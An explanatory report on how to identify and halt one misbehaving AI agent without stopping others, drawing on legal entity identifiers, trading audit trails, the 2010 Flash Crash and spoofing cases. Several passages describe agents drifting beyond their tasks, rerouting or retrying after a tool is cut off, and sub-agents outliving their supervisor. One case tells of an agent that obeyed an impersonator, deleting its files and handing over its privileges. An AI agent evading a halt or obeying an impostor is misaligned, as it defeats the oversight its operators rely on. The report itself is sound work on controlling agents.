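# Identifying an AI agent in order to stop it: legal entity codes, trading audit trails and know-your-agent schemes

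## What is needed to stop one agent without stopping the rest

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods, trading or calling other services, with little human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys and runs it, and its principal, often the same party, is the one it acts for. When an agent does damage, an exchange, regulator, platform, payment network or firm may have the power to stop it. Whoever holds that power can order a market-wide halt, which stops every participant, or a targeted halt, which stops the agent, account or firm at fault and leaves the others running. A targeted halt requires knowing which agent acted and what to shut off.

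In a hypothetical wholesale marketplace, 1,000 purchasing agents buy supplies for 40 firms, with 25 agents per firm. The agents connect through five gateways, companies that relay traffic, and each gateway carries 200 agents from eight firms. One morning, while the other 999 agents are working normally, an agent that buys for a hotel chain misreads an empty stock field and starts ordering disinfectant at any price. It places two orders a second at €500 each, which costs €60,000 a minute and leaves no disinfectant for a hospital's agent to buy.

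For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 that stayed in the analysis involved no stop of any kind. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the obstacle in fraud and deepfake cases was usually that no one had clear authority to act, while in cases involving agentic systems it was usually a lack of technical means.

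### The steps of a targeted halt

The marketplace first has to notice the harm, which it can do from the prices, quantities and times of orders without identifying any agent. A rule that compares each price with yesterday's median would flag the disinfectant within a few seconds. Slow failures are much harder to notice. Perez describes assistants that drift beyond their task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a stop. Software can sometimes predict such violations. Perez cites a monitor that caught 94.7% of them, on average 3.7 steps ahead. But an agent that overpays by 3% on everything could still run for weeks before anyone objects.

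The next step is attribution, which links the orders to whoever is responsible. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) separate the question of which agent caused the outcome from that of which principal answers for it. The first question is urgent when stopping an agent, while the second can usually wait until the refunds. At €1,000 a second, the marketplace needs to identify the agent within seconds, so each order has to carry a link to its sender from the start.

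That link may still not show which agent to stop. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or there is no decisive step because the harm grew out of many individually reasonable actions. If 300 agents had each raised their bids slightly in response to one another, identifying all of them would still leave no single culprit to stop.

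The evidence may also be split between two organisations. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), an affected service sees the harmful actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, while the company hosting the agent's model holds logs that tie each model call to a customer account. Neither can link its records to the other's on its own. Investigators can match the records by hand, with legal process where necessary, but each incident then needs its own investigation across organisations, and agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can trace them.

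The third step is to find the control point, where someone can cut off the activity. Perez notes that a model only produces output, which a conventional program turns into action. Revoking the program's credential, closing its account or severing its connection therefore works whatever the model produces, and does not require the agent's cooperation.

The difficulty is that different companies hold the controls. Perez lists six sites where someone can halt a running agent:

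- the model's generation of new output, typically under the model provider's control;
- the interfaces through which the program reaches tools and services, under the deployer's;
- the server that runs the program, under the deployer's or a cloud company's;
- the servers that run the model, again the model provider's;
- the processors underneath, where a chip maker or regulator may have a say;
- the power supply, which a utility or data centre controls.

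The marketplace, at the far end of the second site, can refuse the agent's calls but cannot shut down the hotel chain's server. It needs a lookup, prepared in advance, that traces an order to a session and an account, and a contact at the gateway who can act within minutes. An ordinary gateway rule may be too coarse. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) observes that a gateway can permit or deny a route, whereas the question about an agent usually concerns the contents of the request, such as the recipient or the amount. A rule that lets agents reach the ordering service, for example, does not limit which orders they may place.

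Someone then has to stop the agent, which need not mean terminating it immediately. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommend stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with graded responses from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. Graded responses are most useful when it is uncertain which agent is responsible. If the marketplace slows its main suspect to one order a minute while a person checks, the possible damage falls from €60,000 a minute to €500, and an innocent firm loses very little if the guess is wrong.

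After cutting off an agent, whoever halted it has to confirm that its activity has ended, a step that is easy to neglect. Perez warns that an agent that loses access to one tool may retry, substitute another or reroute the task, and that instructions already issued may still run. Orders and payments already placed also remain in effect. The EU's AI Act requires several parties to notify one another about a risky system, but on Perez's reading it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. Confirmation is harder when agents create sub-agents. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that continue after their supervising agent has gone, and recommend a shutdown signal that passes down to every sub-agent and a limit on how long each may run. The marketplace therefore needs a list of open orders to cancel, some hours to watch for the same buying pattern from other connections,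 and a record, probably held only by the agent's operator, of which agents created which.

Last, whoever has the power to halt the agent has to keep it from returning. Even if its account is blocked, an operator or an automatic restart can launch the same program on another server under a new account. To recognize the agent, the marketplace needs a fact that stays the same across accounts, usually who operates the agent or on whose behalf, and has to keep it on record for months.

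### How many innocent agents each stop would catch

Whoever has the power to halt agents can identify the source of the same disinfectant order at several levels. Suppose the hotel chain runs its own agents, and the five that buy cleaning supplies share one access key. Those five also share a marketplace account with five other agents. The chain and another of the 40 firms are brands of a single registered company, and 600 of the 1,000 agents run on the same model.

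| Level of the stop | What it does | Innocent agents caught |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Cancels one purchase; the next arrives half a second later | 0 |
| Network session | Drops the connection until the agent reconnects | 0, or 199 if the marketplace sees only the gateway's pooled connection |
| Credential | Refuses the shared access key | 4 |
| Account | Blocks everything under the account | 9 |
| Agent instance | Stops the one running copy | 0 |
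| Operator | Blocks all of the hotel chain's agents | 24 |
| Legal entity | Blocks both brands of the registered company | 49 |
| Underlying model | Withdraws the model from everyone who uses it | 599 |

Stopping an order or a session affects no other agent, but the stop doesn't last. Stopping the operator or the legal entity lasts much longer, but it also stops dozens of well-behaved agents. The agent instance looks like the right level to stop, but it is the hardest to see from outside. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as the model and its supporting software as they run for a particular user, with their own history, tools and memory. It compares an instance to a process in an operating system, where each open copy of a program has its own process number. An instance may not have its own machine to unplug, because one processor may handle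 requests from many instances in a single batch.

Casper and colleagues note that orchestrating software increasingly creates, clones and destroys agents for single tasks, which makes persistent credentials impractical and calls for very short-lived ones. It may be more useful to stop the parent that keeps creating replacements than to stop each agent.

The credential row is the one the operator can most easily improve. If the hotel chain had given each agent its own key, the figure would be 0 instead of 4. Reid and colleagues count shared credentials among the main causes of failed attribution and ask for identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents. Letting an agent use an employee's login is even worse. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* explains that every downstream log then attributes the agent's actions to the employee. If the disinfectant agent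 had logged in as the head of purchasing, revoking the login would have locked out the head of purchasing too.

Perez recounts a real case like the one in the bottom row. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered a defined group, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, the one attribute that would have separated that group from everyone else. It therefore withdrew both models from all users, and full access returned only on July 1.

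### Identifiers and credentials

An identifier is a code that names something. A credential is a digitally signed statement that lets its bearer prove an identity or a permission, which matters when someone has a reason to lie. In everyday use, "credential" also covers passwords and access keys.

Suppose each order in the marketplace carries a field with the agent's number, and the hotel agent is number 417. Nothing prevents another agent from writing 417 in that field. If the marketplace blocks 417 based on that field alone, it may stop the wrong agent while the hotel agent continues as 418. With a credential, the agent signs each order with a secret key, and the marketplace checks the signature against a matching public key that a trusted issuer has vouched for. Only a holder of the secret key could have signed the order. The issuer can also revoke the credential, declaring it invalid before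 it expires, and everyone who checks it will then refuse the agent using it.

Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent accepted the name as proof of identity, shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. So whoever has the authority to halt an agent needs a credential too, because otherwise anyone could halt it by using that person's name.

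Casper and colleagues want each agent to have both a unique identifier and credentials that cover a stated scope, expire, and cannot be transferred. They say the combination would let a counterparty check whom it is dealing with, help attribute actions afterwards, and support intervention. It does not certify good conduct, and the hotel agent's credential would have been valid throughout. Credentials can also be stolen, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge of the agent IDs they propose.

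### Local handles and shared identities

The marketplace can protect itself without knowing who the agent is, as long as it has a local identifier it can block, such as a session number, an access key or an account. According to Perez, the AI platform Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing where the agents came from, and their developer, OpenAI, traced the attack to its own test four days later. Chocron and colleagues also use the case to distinguish stopping particular harmful actions from identifying the deployment behind them.

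A local handle does not identify an agent on other services. If the hotel agent also buys at a second marketplace, it has a different account there, so the first marketplace can send a warning but cannot identify the account to stop. Chan and colleagues make this point about the handles now in use. Access keys, and the OAuth tokens that let software act for a user without the user's password, belong to a single service. They cannot link an agent's activity across services or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one.

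A shared identity is one that many venues recognise. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means authenticating a person or company and then linking an agent or its actions to that legal identity, as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and disclose it only when someone has grounds to ask. Binding still reduces anonymity, leaked records could help attackers choose targets, and an identifier is useful only where other parties recognise it.

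Someone must also issue the identifier. Reid and colleagues note that on the open internet there may be no party with the standing to do so, and that an agent can then appear as a different agent at its next interaction. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. This hardly matters for a halt at one venue, but it matters a great deal for warning other venues, getting the operator to fix the fault at its source, and keeping the agent out.

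### Why trading is the precedent

Securities markets have faced these problems for more than a decade. Their participants include algorithms that act faster than any person can follow, their exchanges and regulators can halt trading, and their rules require participants to identify themselves. They also have market-wide circuit breakers, which suspend trading for everyone when prices fall by a set amount, without anyone needing to know who caused the fall. In the disinfectant case, an equivalent halt would also stop 999 agents that had done no harm, including the hospital's.

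An order normally reaches an exchange through a member firm that the exchange has already admitted, so the exchange knows which company to call, but an agent on the open web does not have to go through such a firm. Stopping a single agent is therefore easier in trading, and if a targeted halt proves slow or imprecise there, it is unlikely to work better elsewhere.

Three kinds of system are relevant to stopping one agent without stopping the rest. Entity codes, chiefly the Legal Entity Identifier, give each company a single identifier that every venue can use. Audit trails, the largest example here being the US Consolidated Audit Trail, record orders so that regulators can trace them to their source. In know-your-agent checks, named after banks' know-your-customer checks, a business verifies an agent's identity and authority before dealing with it.

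## From 2008: the Legal Entity Identifier gives trading firms a common code

When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the firms that had dealt with it needed to know how much they stood to lose. Few could work that out quickly, because Lehman was made up of many companies. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, counts 209 registered subsidiaries, insolvency proceedings involving more than eighty jurisdictions and over $1 trillion of creditor claims in the United States alone. An internal Lehman document puts the number of consolidated subsidiaries at over 1,200, presumably because it uses a different definition.

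A bank might have lent money to one of these companies, traded derivatives with another and held bonds from a third, with each department using its own name or customer number for the counterparty. To find its total exposure, the bank had to recognise all three as parts of Lehman. This took counterparties "quite some time", according to Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017). Regulators could not foresee the consequences of Lehman's failure. The Office of Financial Research, a US Treasury office that later led the work on a common code, partly attributes this to the lack of an industry-wide standard for linking financial data to the entities involved.

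Even a single company could be hard to recognise. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, listed five spellings of J.P. Morgan's name in *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012), including "Morgan", "JP Morgan" and "JPM". Software may read these as five different firms.

Adding up exposures can tolerate more delay than stopping a trader. In September 2008, having the total by the next morning would have been a great improvement, whereas the disinfectant orders in the marketplace example cost €60,000 a minute. Regulators designed the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) for adding up exposures, and most of its limits as a tool for halting agents follow from that.

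### Why regulators had to build it

At their Cannes summit in 2011, the G20 leaders asked the FSB to recommend how to govern a global identifier. A common code would save the financial industry money, but the industry had tried several times and failed to create one. The FSB gave two reasons for this. Each firm preferred its own numbering system because switching to another was expensive, and a code is of little use to the first firms that acquire it, just as a telephone was of little use to its first owners. The FSB concluded that regulators would probably have to make the code compulsory in some reports. Identifiers for AI agents face the same difficulty, since a marketplace gains little from checking a code that few agents carry.

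Compulsion creates a problem of its own, because firms that must buy a code cannot walk away from an overpriced one. The FSB therefore proposed a structure in which public authorities supervise a non-profit body, which in turn supervises competing issuers:

- The Regulatory Oversight Committee, made up of financial regulators and other public authorities, sets policy.
- The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which the FSB established under Swiss law in 2014, runs the system and publishes the data.
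- Accredited issuers, including data companies, stock exchanges and business registries, take applications, check them and assign codes.

The International Organization for Standardization published the code's format as ISO 17442 in May 2012, and the committee first met in 2013. By August 2026 there were 40 issuers. A code does not depend on its issuer's survival. When the Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing LEIs in the second quarter of 2026, a newly accredited Croatian agency took over the LEIs that the exchange had managed in Croatia.

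Issuers may charge only enough to recover their costs. In the United States, registration costs roughly $50 to $100, and so does each annual renewal, according to the Federal Register's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026), a rule by nine US financial agencies. Anyone can download all the codes and their accompanying data for free.

### The 20 characters and the data behind them

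ISO's *Financial services — Legal entity identifier (LEI)* (2020) specifies a code of 18 letters or digits followed by two check digits. The characters carry no information about the firm's country, industry or group. Two subsidiaries of one bank can therefore have codes that look nothing alike, and adding up exposures to the whole bank requires the reference data linked to the codes.

Those data come in two levels. Level 1 covers who the entity is: its legal name, legal form, registered address, headquarters and number in the local business register. Level 2, which GLEIF began collecting in May 2017, covers who owns it. Each entity names its direct and ultimate parents, the companies that include it in their consolidated accounts, or gives a reason for naming none. The entity is supposed to renew its code every year by reviewing the data with the code's issuer. If it doesn't, the code's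 status changes to "lapsed".

The check digits let software check that a code is well formed without looking it up. The software replaces each letter with a two-digit number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11, and so on up to 35 for Z), reads the result as one long number, and divides it by 97. A well-formed LEI leaves a remainder of 1.

The exchange-traded fund Voya Ultra Short Income ETF has the LEI 254900FKI2RDASVD0175. In its filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the fund reported the code with the digit 1 in place of the letter I.

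| | Code | As a number | Remainder after division by 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 254900FKI2RDASVD0175 | 25490015201822713102831130175 | 1 |
| As filed | 254900FK12RDASVD0175 | 2549001520122713102831130175 | 69 |

The issuer calculated the check digits, 75, by the same arithmetic. With 00 in their place, the number leaves a remainder of 23, and 98 − 23 = 75.

The SEC could have caught this error by running the test, which takes a few lines of code. The test catches every case in which one digit is mistyped as another, or one letter as another. These errors change the long number by between 1 and 25 times a power of ten, which is never divisible by 97 because 97 is prime. Mistyping a letter as a digit, or the reverse, also shifts everything to its left by one place, so the test isn't guaranteed to catch it, but it should miss only about one such error in 97.

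The test can't stop someone from lying. Another fund could copy Voya's code from the public database, and the remainder would still be 1. A liar could also make up 18 characters and calculate the matching check digits. Tesseract Academy's *Forty-five days before the LEI becomes the US entity standard* (2026), an audit of LEIs in SEC data, found eleven codes that pass the test but belong to nobody. It also found three funds that had reported one another's valid codes in a circle, probably because a column had shifted in someone's spreadsheet or reporting software. These errors look like accidents, but deliberate impersonation would pass the test just as easily.

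An LEI identifies an organisation but does not prove that whoever presents the code is that organisation. Anyone can detect an invented code by looking it up in GLEIF's database, but the lookup won't show that a real code has been copied. GLEIF has since added a signed version, the verifiable LEI. GLEIF's *Global Business Starts With Trust* describes it as cryptographic proof of an organisation's identity and of who may act for it.

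### "No LEI, no trade"

Rules on reporting derivatives trades were the first to require the code. It became hard to avoid in Europe when the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation began to apply on 3 January 2018. Under that regulation, investment firms send regulators a report on each transaction, which must identify any client that is a legal person by its LEI. *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that a firm may not provide a service that would trigger such a report until it has the client's LEI. This applies wherever the client is based, even if its home country has no LEI rules. The industry summarised the rule as "No LEI, no trade", a phrase that Hamblin (2017), in *ESMA grants last-minute relief on LEI requirements under MiFID II*, records among firms' complaints in the last days of 2017.

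Many clients still had no code two weeks before the deadline. On 20 December, ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, relaxed the rules for six months. An investment firm could serve a client that had no LEI if the firm first obtained the documents it needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. Trading venues, which had to report an LEI for the issuer of each security they listed, could report their own code when a non-EU issuer had none. AIMA's *ESMA statement on client LEIs* (2017), a notice from a hedge fund association, adds that the investment firm had to apply immediately and submit its transaction report once the code arrived.

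Even with the relief, the rule remained a check on entry. A broker checks for the code when it takes on a client, before the first trade. After that, the code matters mainly in transaction reports, which describe trades that have already happened. According to a briefing by the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), ESMA originally planned to reject a report if the LEI was missing or had been issued after the trade. Rejecting a report does not undo the trade, and the test does not cover the client's behaviour, so a fund that is properly admitted in January and starts trading erratically in March still has a valid LEI.

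A regulator also cannot stop a firm by letting its code expire. A-Team Insight explained in an article from about 2019 that EU rules made supervised financial firms renew their LEIs, but not the unsupervised organisations they often trade with, so a client's code could lapse while it kept trading. In their joint rule, the US agencies note that an unrenewed LEI can still identify an entity, and that an agency may choose to accept lapsed ones. This is sensible for reporting, where an old code is far better than none, but it means the system has no equivalent of revoking a credential. To stop a firm that is already trading, someone has to cut its connection or close its account, and the LEI can at most help them find the right account.

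Requiring LEIs got firms to sign up. According to the timeline in GLEIF's *ISO 17442 The LEI Code Structure*, the number of codes reached one million in 2017, as firms prepared for the EU rule, and two million in 2022. By then India's central bank had required LEIs for cross-border transactions, and requirements in South Korea and Japan followed.

The United States has moved more cautiously. Nine US agencies adopted the LEI as their common standard for legal entities, effective 1 October 2026, but the rule does not require anyone to obtain or report one. Each agency would have to impose any such requirement through further rules, and it may also accept other identifiers or make the LEI optional.

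### How complete the register is

At the end of August 2026 the database held 3,157,150 LEIs for active entities, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026). Of all the codes, 1,195,418 had lapsed, equal to about 38% of the active total. The share appears to have grown with the system, since A-Team Insight reported 26% in about 2019. Renewal also varies widely between countries. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) for the second quarter gives a renewal rate of 89.8% in Japan, while in China 97.8% of codes were not renewed.

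GLEIF reports an average data quality score of 99.99 for the same August, even though more than a million codes had lapsed. The score reflects automatic checks on the records, and the checks for timeliness found no failures. Evidently a record passes if it is correctly marked as lapsed, however old its address may be. Anyone can challenge an error, and issuers took five days on average to close a challenge that month. That is quick for a public register but too slow for a marketplace that finds the wrong company's name behind a code while orders are still arriving.

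The ownership data are much thinner than they first appear. About 99% of registrants have reported on their parents, which sounds nearly complete, but most of those reports name no parent. In the GLEIF figures for June 2026:

- 4% of entities name a direct parent that has an LEI;
- 4% have a direct parent without one;
- 89% report no direct parent under the accounting definition;
- 3% keep the information private.

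Many of the 89% may well be right, since a company that belongs to a private individual, for instance, has no parent company to name. But a parent is defined by consolidated accounts, so two firms under the same person's control can look unrelated. Issuers had fully corroborated only 51.2% of the recorded links to a parent, and 42.6% rested on the entity's word alone. Peixoto (2026), in *gleif_ownership*, built a network from the database as it stood on 1 October 2026 and found 170,510 links from a company to a direct or ultimate parent. Only 20,579 of them, about 12%, gave the percentage held, and a few of those percentages exceeded 100. Four entities had reported themselves as their own parent.

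This matters because the original problem was tracing ownership. The FSB had called data on corporate hierarchies "essential" for adding up risk across a group. Today, an investigator who starts from one subsidiary of a group like Lehman can get its exact legal identity immediately, but may not get a complete list of its sister companies.

The Tesseract Academy audit is the most detailed recent test of how well the code works outside GLEIF's own database. Its researchers compared the SEC's register of 981,355 entities, GLEIF's database and one quarter's fund filings, all downloaded on 17 August 2026. Only 773 entries in the SEC register had anything in the LEI field, and 106 of those were not valid LEIs but entries such as telephone numbers, entity names and 35 instances of "N/A". Yet the SEC already had many of the missing codes. In that quarter, 1,973 funds and other registrants had given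 their LEIs on other SEC forms, but the main register showed only 12 of them.

Where firms did report codes in those filings, they mostly got them right. About 3.4 million portfolio holdings had a valid LEI for the issuer, and only 19 had a code that failed the check digits. Of the 12,604 fund series that the researchers could match between GLEIF's records and the filings, all but 100 had the same LEI in both. Tesseract Academy sells audits of this kind and has a commercial reason to find faults, but it worked from public files and released the code for its analysis. Typing errors therefore seem to be a minor problem. A regulator is much more likely to find no LEI at all, and in a little under 1% of the matched funds, a stop based on the reported LEI would have missed its target or hit a different fund.

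### The hotel chain's code

Suppose the marketplace from the earlier example copies the EU rule. It asks every firm for an LEI before admitting the firm's agents, and the marketplace's software attaches that code to every order from the firm's accounts. Each firm would pay no more per year than the runaway disinfectant orders cost in about a tenth of a second.

When those orders start, the marketplace can use the code to identify the registered company behind them. For most of the 40 firms, that would narrow the search from 1,000 agents to 25. For the hotel chain, which shares a registered company and so an LEI with another brand, it would leave 50. To find the agent at fault, the marketplace has to check its own sessions and access keys, which it could have done without an LEI. The company cannot buy a code for each agent, because an agent is not a legal entity and cannot enter into contracts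 in its own right. Identifying a single agent requires another kind of identifier, such as the tags for individual algorithms that the same package of EU rules introduced.

The LEI record is also of little help in reaching someone who can fix the fault, because it lists registered and headquarters addresses but no telephone number for the person on duty.

The code becomes more useful once the immediate damage has stopped. If a second marketplace used by the hotel agent also keeps LEIs on file, it can match a warning from the first to the company's account within seconds. Because the warning identifies the company but not the agent, the second marketplace would probably do better to slow the company's orders and check them for disinfectant than to block all 50 agents.

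All of this assumes that the operator has an LEI, and many potential operators cannot get one. The standard excludes natural persons unless they act in a business capacity. Sole traders are eligible under ISO's rules, but commenters on the US joint rule said that sole proprietorships and general partnerships in certain states cannot obtain a code. A company that has never needed a code for trading or reporting may not have applied for one. A private individual who connects a 1,001st agent to the marketplace from a home computer has no code to give. The marketplace can turn that person away, as an EU broker must turn away a company without an LEI, or it can let the agent in and rely on the account and the connection if something goes wrong.

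## 2010 and 2012: two market failures and the search for their source

Two automated trading failures in the United States, on 6 May 2010 and 1 August 2012, happened before firms widely used LEIs. A company code would have changed little in either case, because the orders came through firms the exchanges had already admitted. In 2010 it was hard to tell which of thousands of identifiable traders was causing the harm. In 2012 a single known firm was causing all of it, but its staff could not find the computer responsible.

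### Five seconds without trading

The 2010 failure, known as the Flash Crash, began in a futures contract called the E-mini S&P 500. The contract follows an index of 500 large American companies, and in May 2010 each contract represented about $55,000 worth of shares. It trades only on Globex, the electronic market of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Traders can see how many contracts others want to buy or sell at the ten best buying and selling prices, but not who placed the orders.

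Prices had been slipping all day on bad economic news from Europe. The E-mini then fell 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. New York time and another 1.7% in 15 seconds at 2:45, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), a court filing by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The main share indices fell by 5 to 6%. At 2:45:28 the CME's software stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 they were almost back to their level before the plunge.

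The pause came from a safeguard called Stop Logic, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues describe in *The Flash Crash*. Many traders leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next, and so on. Stop Logic pauses trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about half a percent, regardless of who is selling. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

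By that point almost nobody was left to buy. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, said in a speech titled *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that traders were bidding for about 100,000 contracts in the morning, under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 roughly four minutes later.

It is hard to prove that the pause caused the recovery, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without it. But stopping the main seller certainly didn't cause it. The fund that regulators later placed at the centre of events sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and roughly 40,000 after it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a derivatives trade press article, reports that the fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The market recovered while the largest known source of selling pressure was still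 active, which is fairly good evidence that a pause can work without anyone identifying the source.

The pause covered only the E-mini, though, and hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed while the E-mini was recovering. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some sold for a penny or less. Trading firms told Berman's colleagues that they had pulled back because their own risk limits had tripped, or because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Each firm paused in its own way and at a different time.

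The SEC then approved a trial in which exchanges pause trading in a single stock if its price moves 10% or more within five minutes. By October, these pauses had interrupted trading in about a dozen stocks. A pause still stops every participant, but only in that stock, and it requires no more information about the source than Stop Logic did.

### Twelve days to find a seller, five months to explain its part

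Twelve days after the crash, the CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). About 250 firms had traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, and the staff singled out one that had sold without buying from 2:32 to 2:51. Reuters, citing internal documents, had already reported on 14 May that the seller was the fund manager Waddell & Reed.

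The regulators knew who had sold, but not whether the selling had caused the crash. Berman explained that the seller's individual trades did not match the price moves, and that it had sold half of its contracts after 2:45, when the market was recovering. To judge the seller's role, the staff had to work out how everyone else had reacted to its selling.

The CFTC collected the E-mini data within a few weeks because a single exchange held all of it. Every stock exchange had its own formats and databases, so stock data was much harder to assemble. A dedicated SEC team spent three months combining it, finishing in mid-August. Even then, the staff mostly analyzed trading minute by minute, because market participants had warned them that nobody could reliably reconstruct events to the millisecond. Meanwhile, teams of 20 or more people interviewed trading firms, up to three or four a day. Berman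 thought a consolidated audit trail, which the SEC had proposed that May, would have saved a few months.

The final staff report appeared at the start of October. A mutual fund group had set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. Heavy trading therefore made it sell faster, even when the cause was other firms trying to exit their positions.

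It isn't obvious that a better-informed CME should have stopped this fund. The order was an ordinary hedge and made up less than 2% of the contracts traded that day. In *Crash Cart*, a response to the staff report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". Reid and colleagues describe a case in which harm grows out of many individually reasonable actions, and it fits the afternoon rather well. A price limit inside the fund's own program may have been the useful stop, because it would have slowed the selling without anyone having to trace it.

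### What 15,000 account numbers could reveal

The staff report drew partly on an early version of a study by Kirilenko and colleagues, which is still a good test of what attribution can achieve with nearly ideal trading records. Several of the researchers worked for the CFTC, so they could use confidential exchange data on every E-mini trade during stock market hours from 3 to 6 May. Each record showed the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the second, and which side had accepted an order already waiting in the market.

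More than 15,000 accounts traded over the four days. None carried a label such as "market maker", so the researchers sorted them by behaviour. They looked first for intermediaries, accounts that buy and sell all day without building up a large holding. An account qualified if it met three conditions on the days from 3 to 5 May:

- it traded at least 10 contracts on one or more of the days;
- its net position at the close averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume;
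- its position during the day, measured every minute, typically stayed within 0.5% of its daily volume from where it closed (the researchers took the root mean square of the gaps, then averaged the three days).

An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could thus end the day about 500 contracts up or down, but for most of the day its position had to stay within about 50 contracts of its closing level.

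| Category | Rule | Earliest time an exchange could apply it to 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Trader | Among the 16 intermediaries with the most trades | Before the market opened |
| Market Maker | Any other intermediary | Before the market opened |
| Small Trader | Fewer than 10 contracts that day | At the close |
| Fundamental Buyer | At least 10 contracts, with net purchases of 15% or more of its volume | At the close |
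| Fundamental Seller | At least 10 contracts, with net sales of 15% or more of its volume | At the close |
| Opportunistic Trader | Everyone else | At the close |

While prices were falling, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, but an account is classified as a Fundamental Seller by its position at the end of the day. An exchange deciding whether to halt an account at 2:40 p.m. could have seen that it was selling heavily, but not whether it would buy the contracts back an hour later.

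The 16 High Frequency Traders would have been easy to list in advance but a poor target. They accounted for about 34% of trading on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. The researchers compared second-by-second changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in the price, and found that the relationship did not change significantly while the price fell, although it did for the Market Makers. The intermediaries' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale.

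Still, the fast traders were not harmless. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, and the price fell further. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that High Frequency Traders had not triggered the crash but had worsened the volatility. But an exchange that cut them off would have halted accounts that were mostly trading as usual, and removed more than a quarter of the market's activity when buyers were already scarce.

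The study also missed orders that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them, because it covered only completed trades. One trader had been placing and cancelling enormous orders for more than two hours before the crash.

### Sarao, a trader the exchange already knew

Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis from home in London, mostly through a company that employed only him. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer, where other traders could see them but they would probably not be filled. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved. The orders made it look as if many sellers were waiting, which encouraged others to accept lower prices, and Sarao profited by trading on the dips and rebounds. Placing orders while intending to cancel them is called spoofing.

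On 6 May Sarao kept these orders in the market from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m., and they eventually totalled 3,600 contracts. The program replaced or modified them more than 19,000 times, and none of them led to a trade. He made about $879,000 that day.

Sarao's orders could be traced to him. In the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015), an FBI agent explains that every order on Globex must carry a "Tag 50 ID", a code that a broker assigns to an individual trader. Sarao had been a member of the CME since 2008, and two days before the crash he was the fifth-largest trader of E-minis. The exchange had also contacted him in March 2009 about orders that he entered and cancelled before the market opened. On 23 March 2010 it told his broker that his orders had just produced 1,613 rejection messages in five minutes, apparently because other traders were trying to accept orders that he had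 already cancelled.

The broker's compliance staff investigated and found an automated program deleting a huge number of orders every second. So about six weeks before the crash, the exchange and the broker had between them identified the trader, the account and the program. When the broker told Sarao that this was not allowed, he apologised and said he had been showing a friend what other traders did all day, but he then carried on. The CME wrote to him again, about his orders before the opening, in a letter dated 6 May 2010. Later that month he told his broker that he had called the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass".

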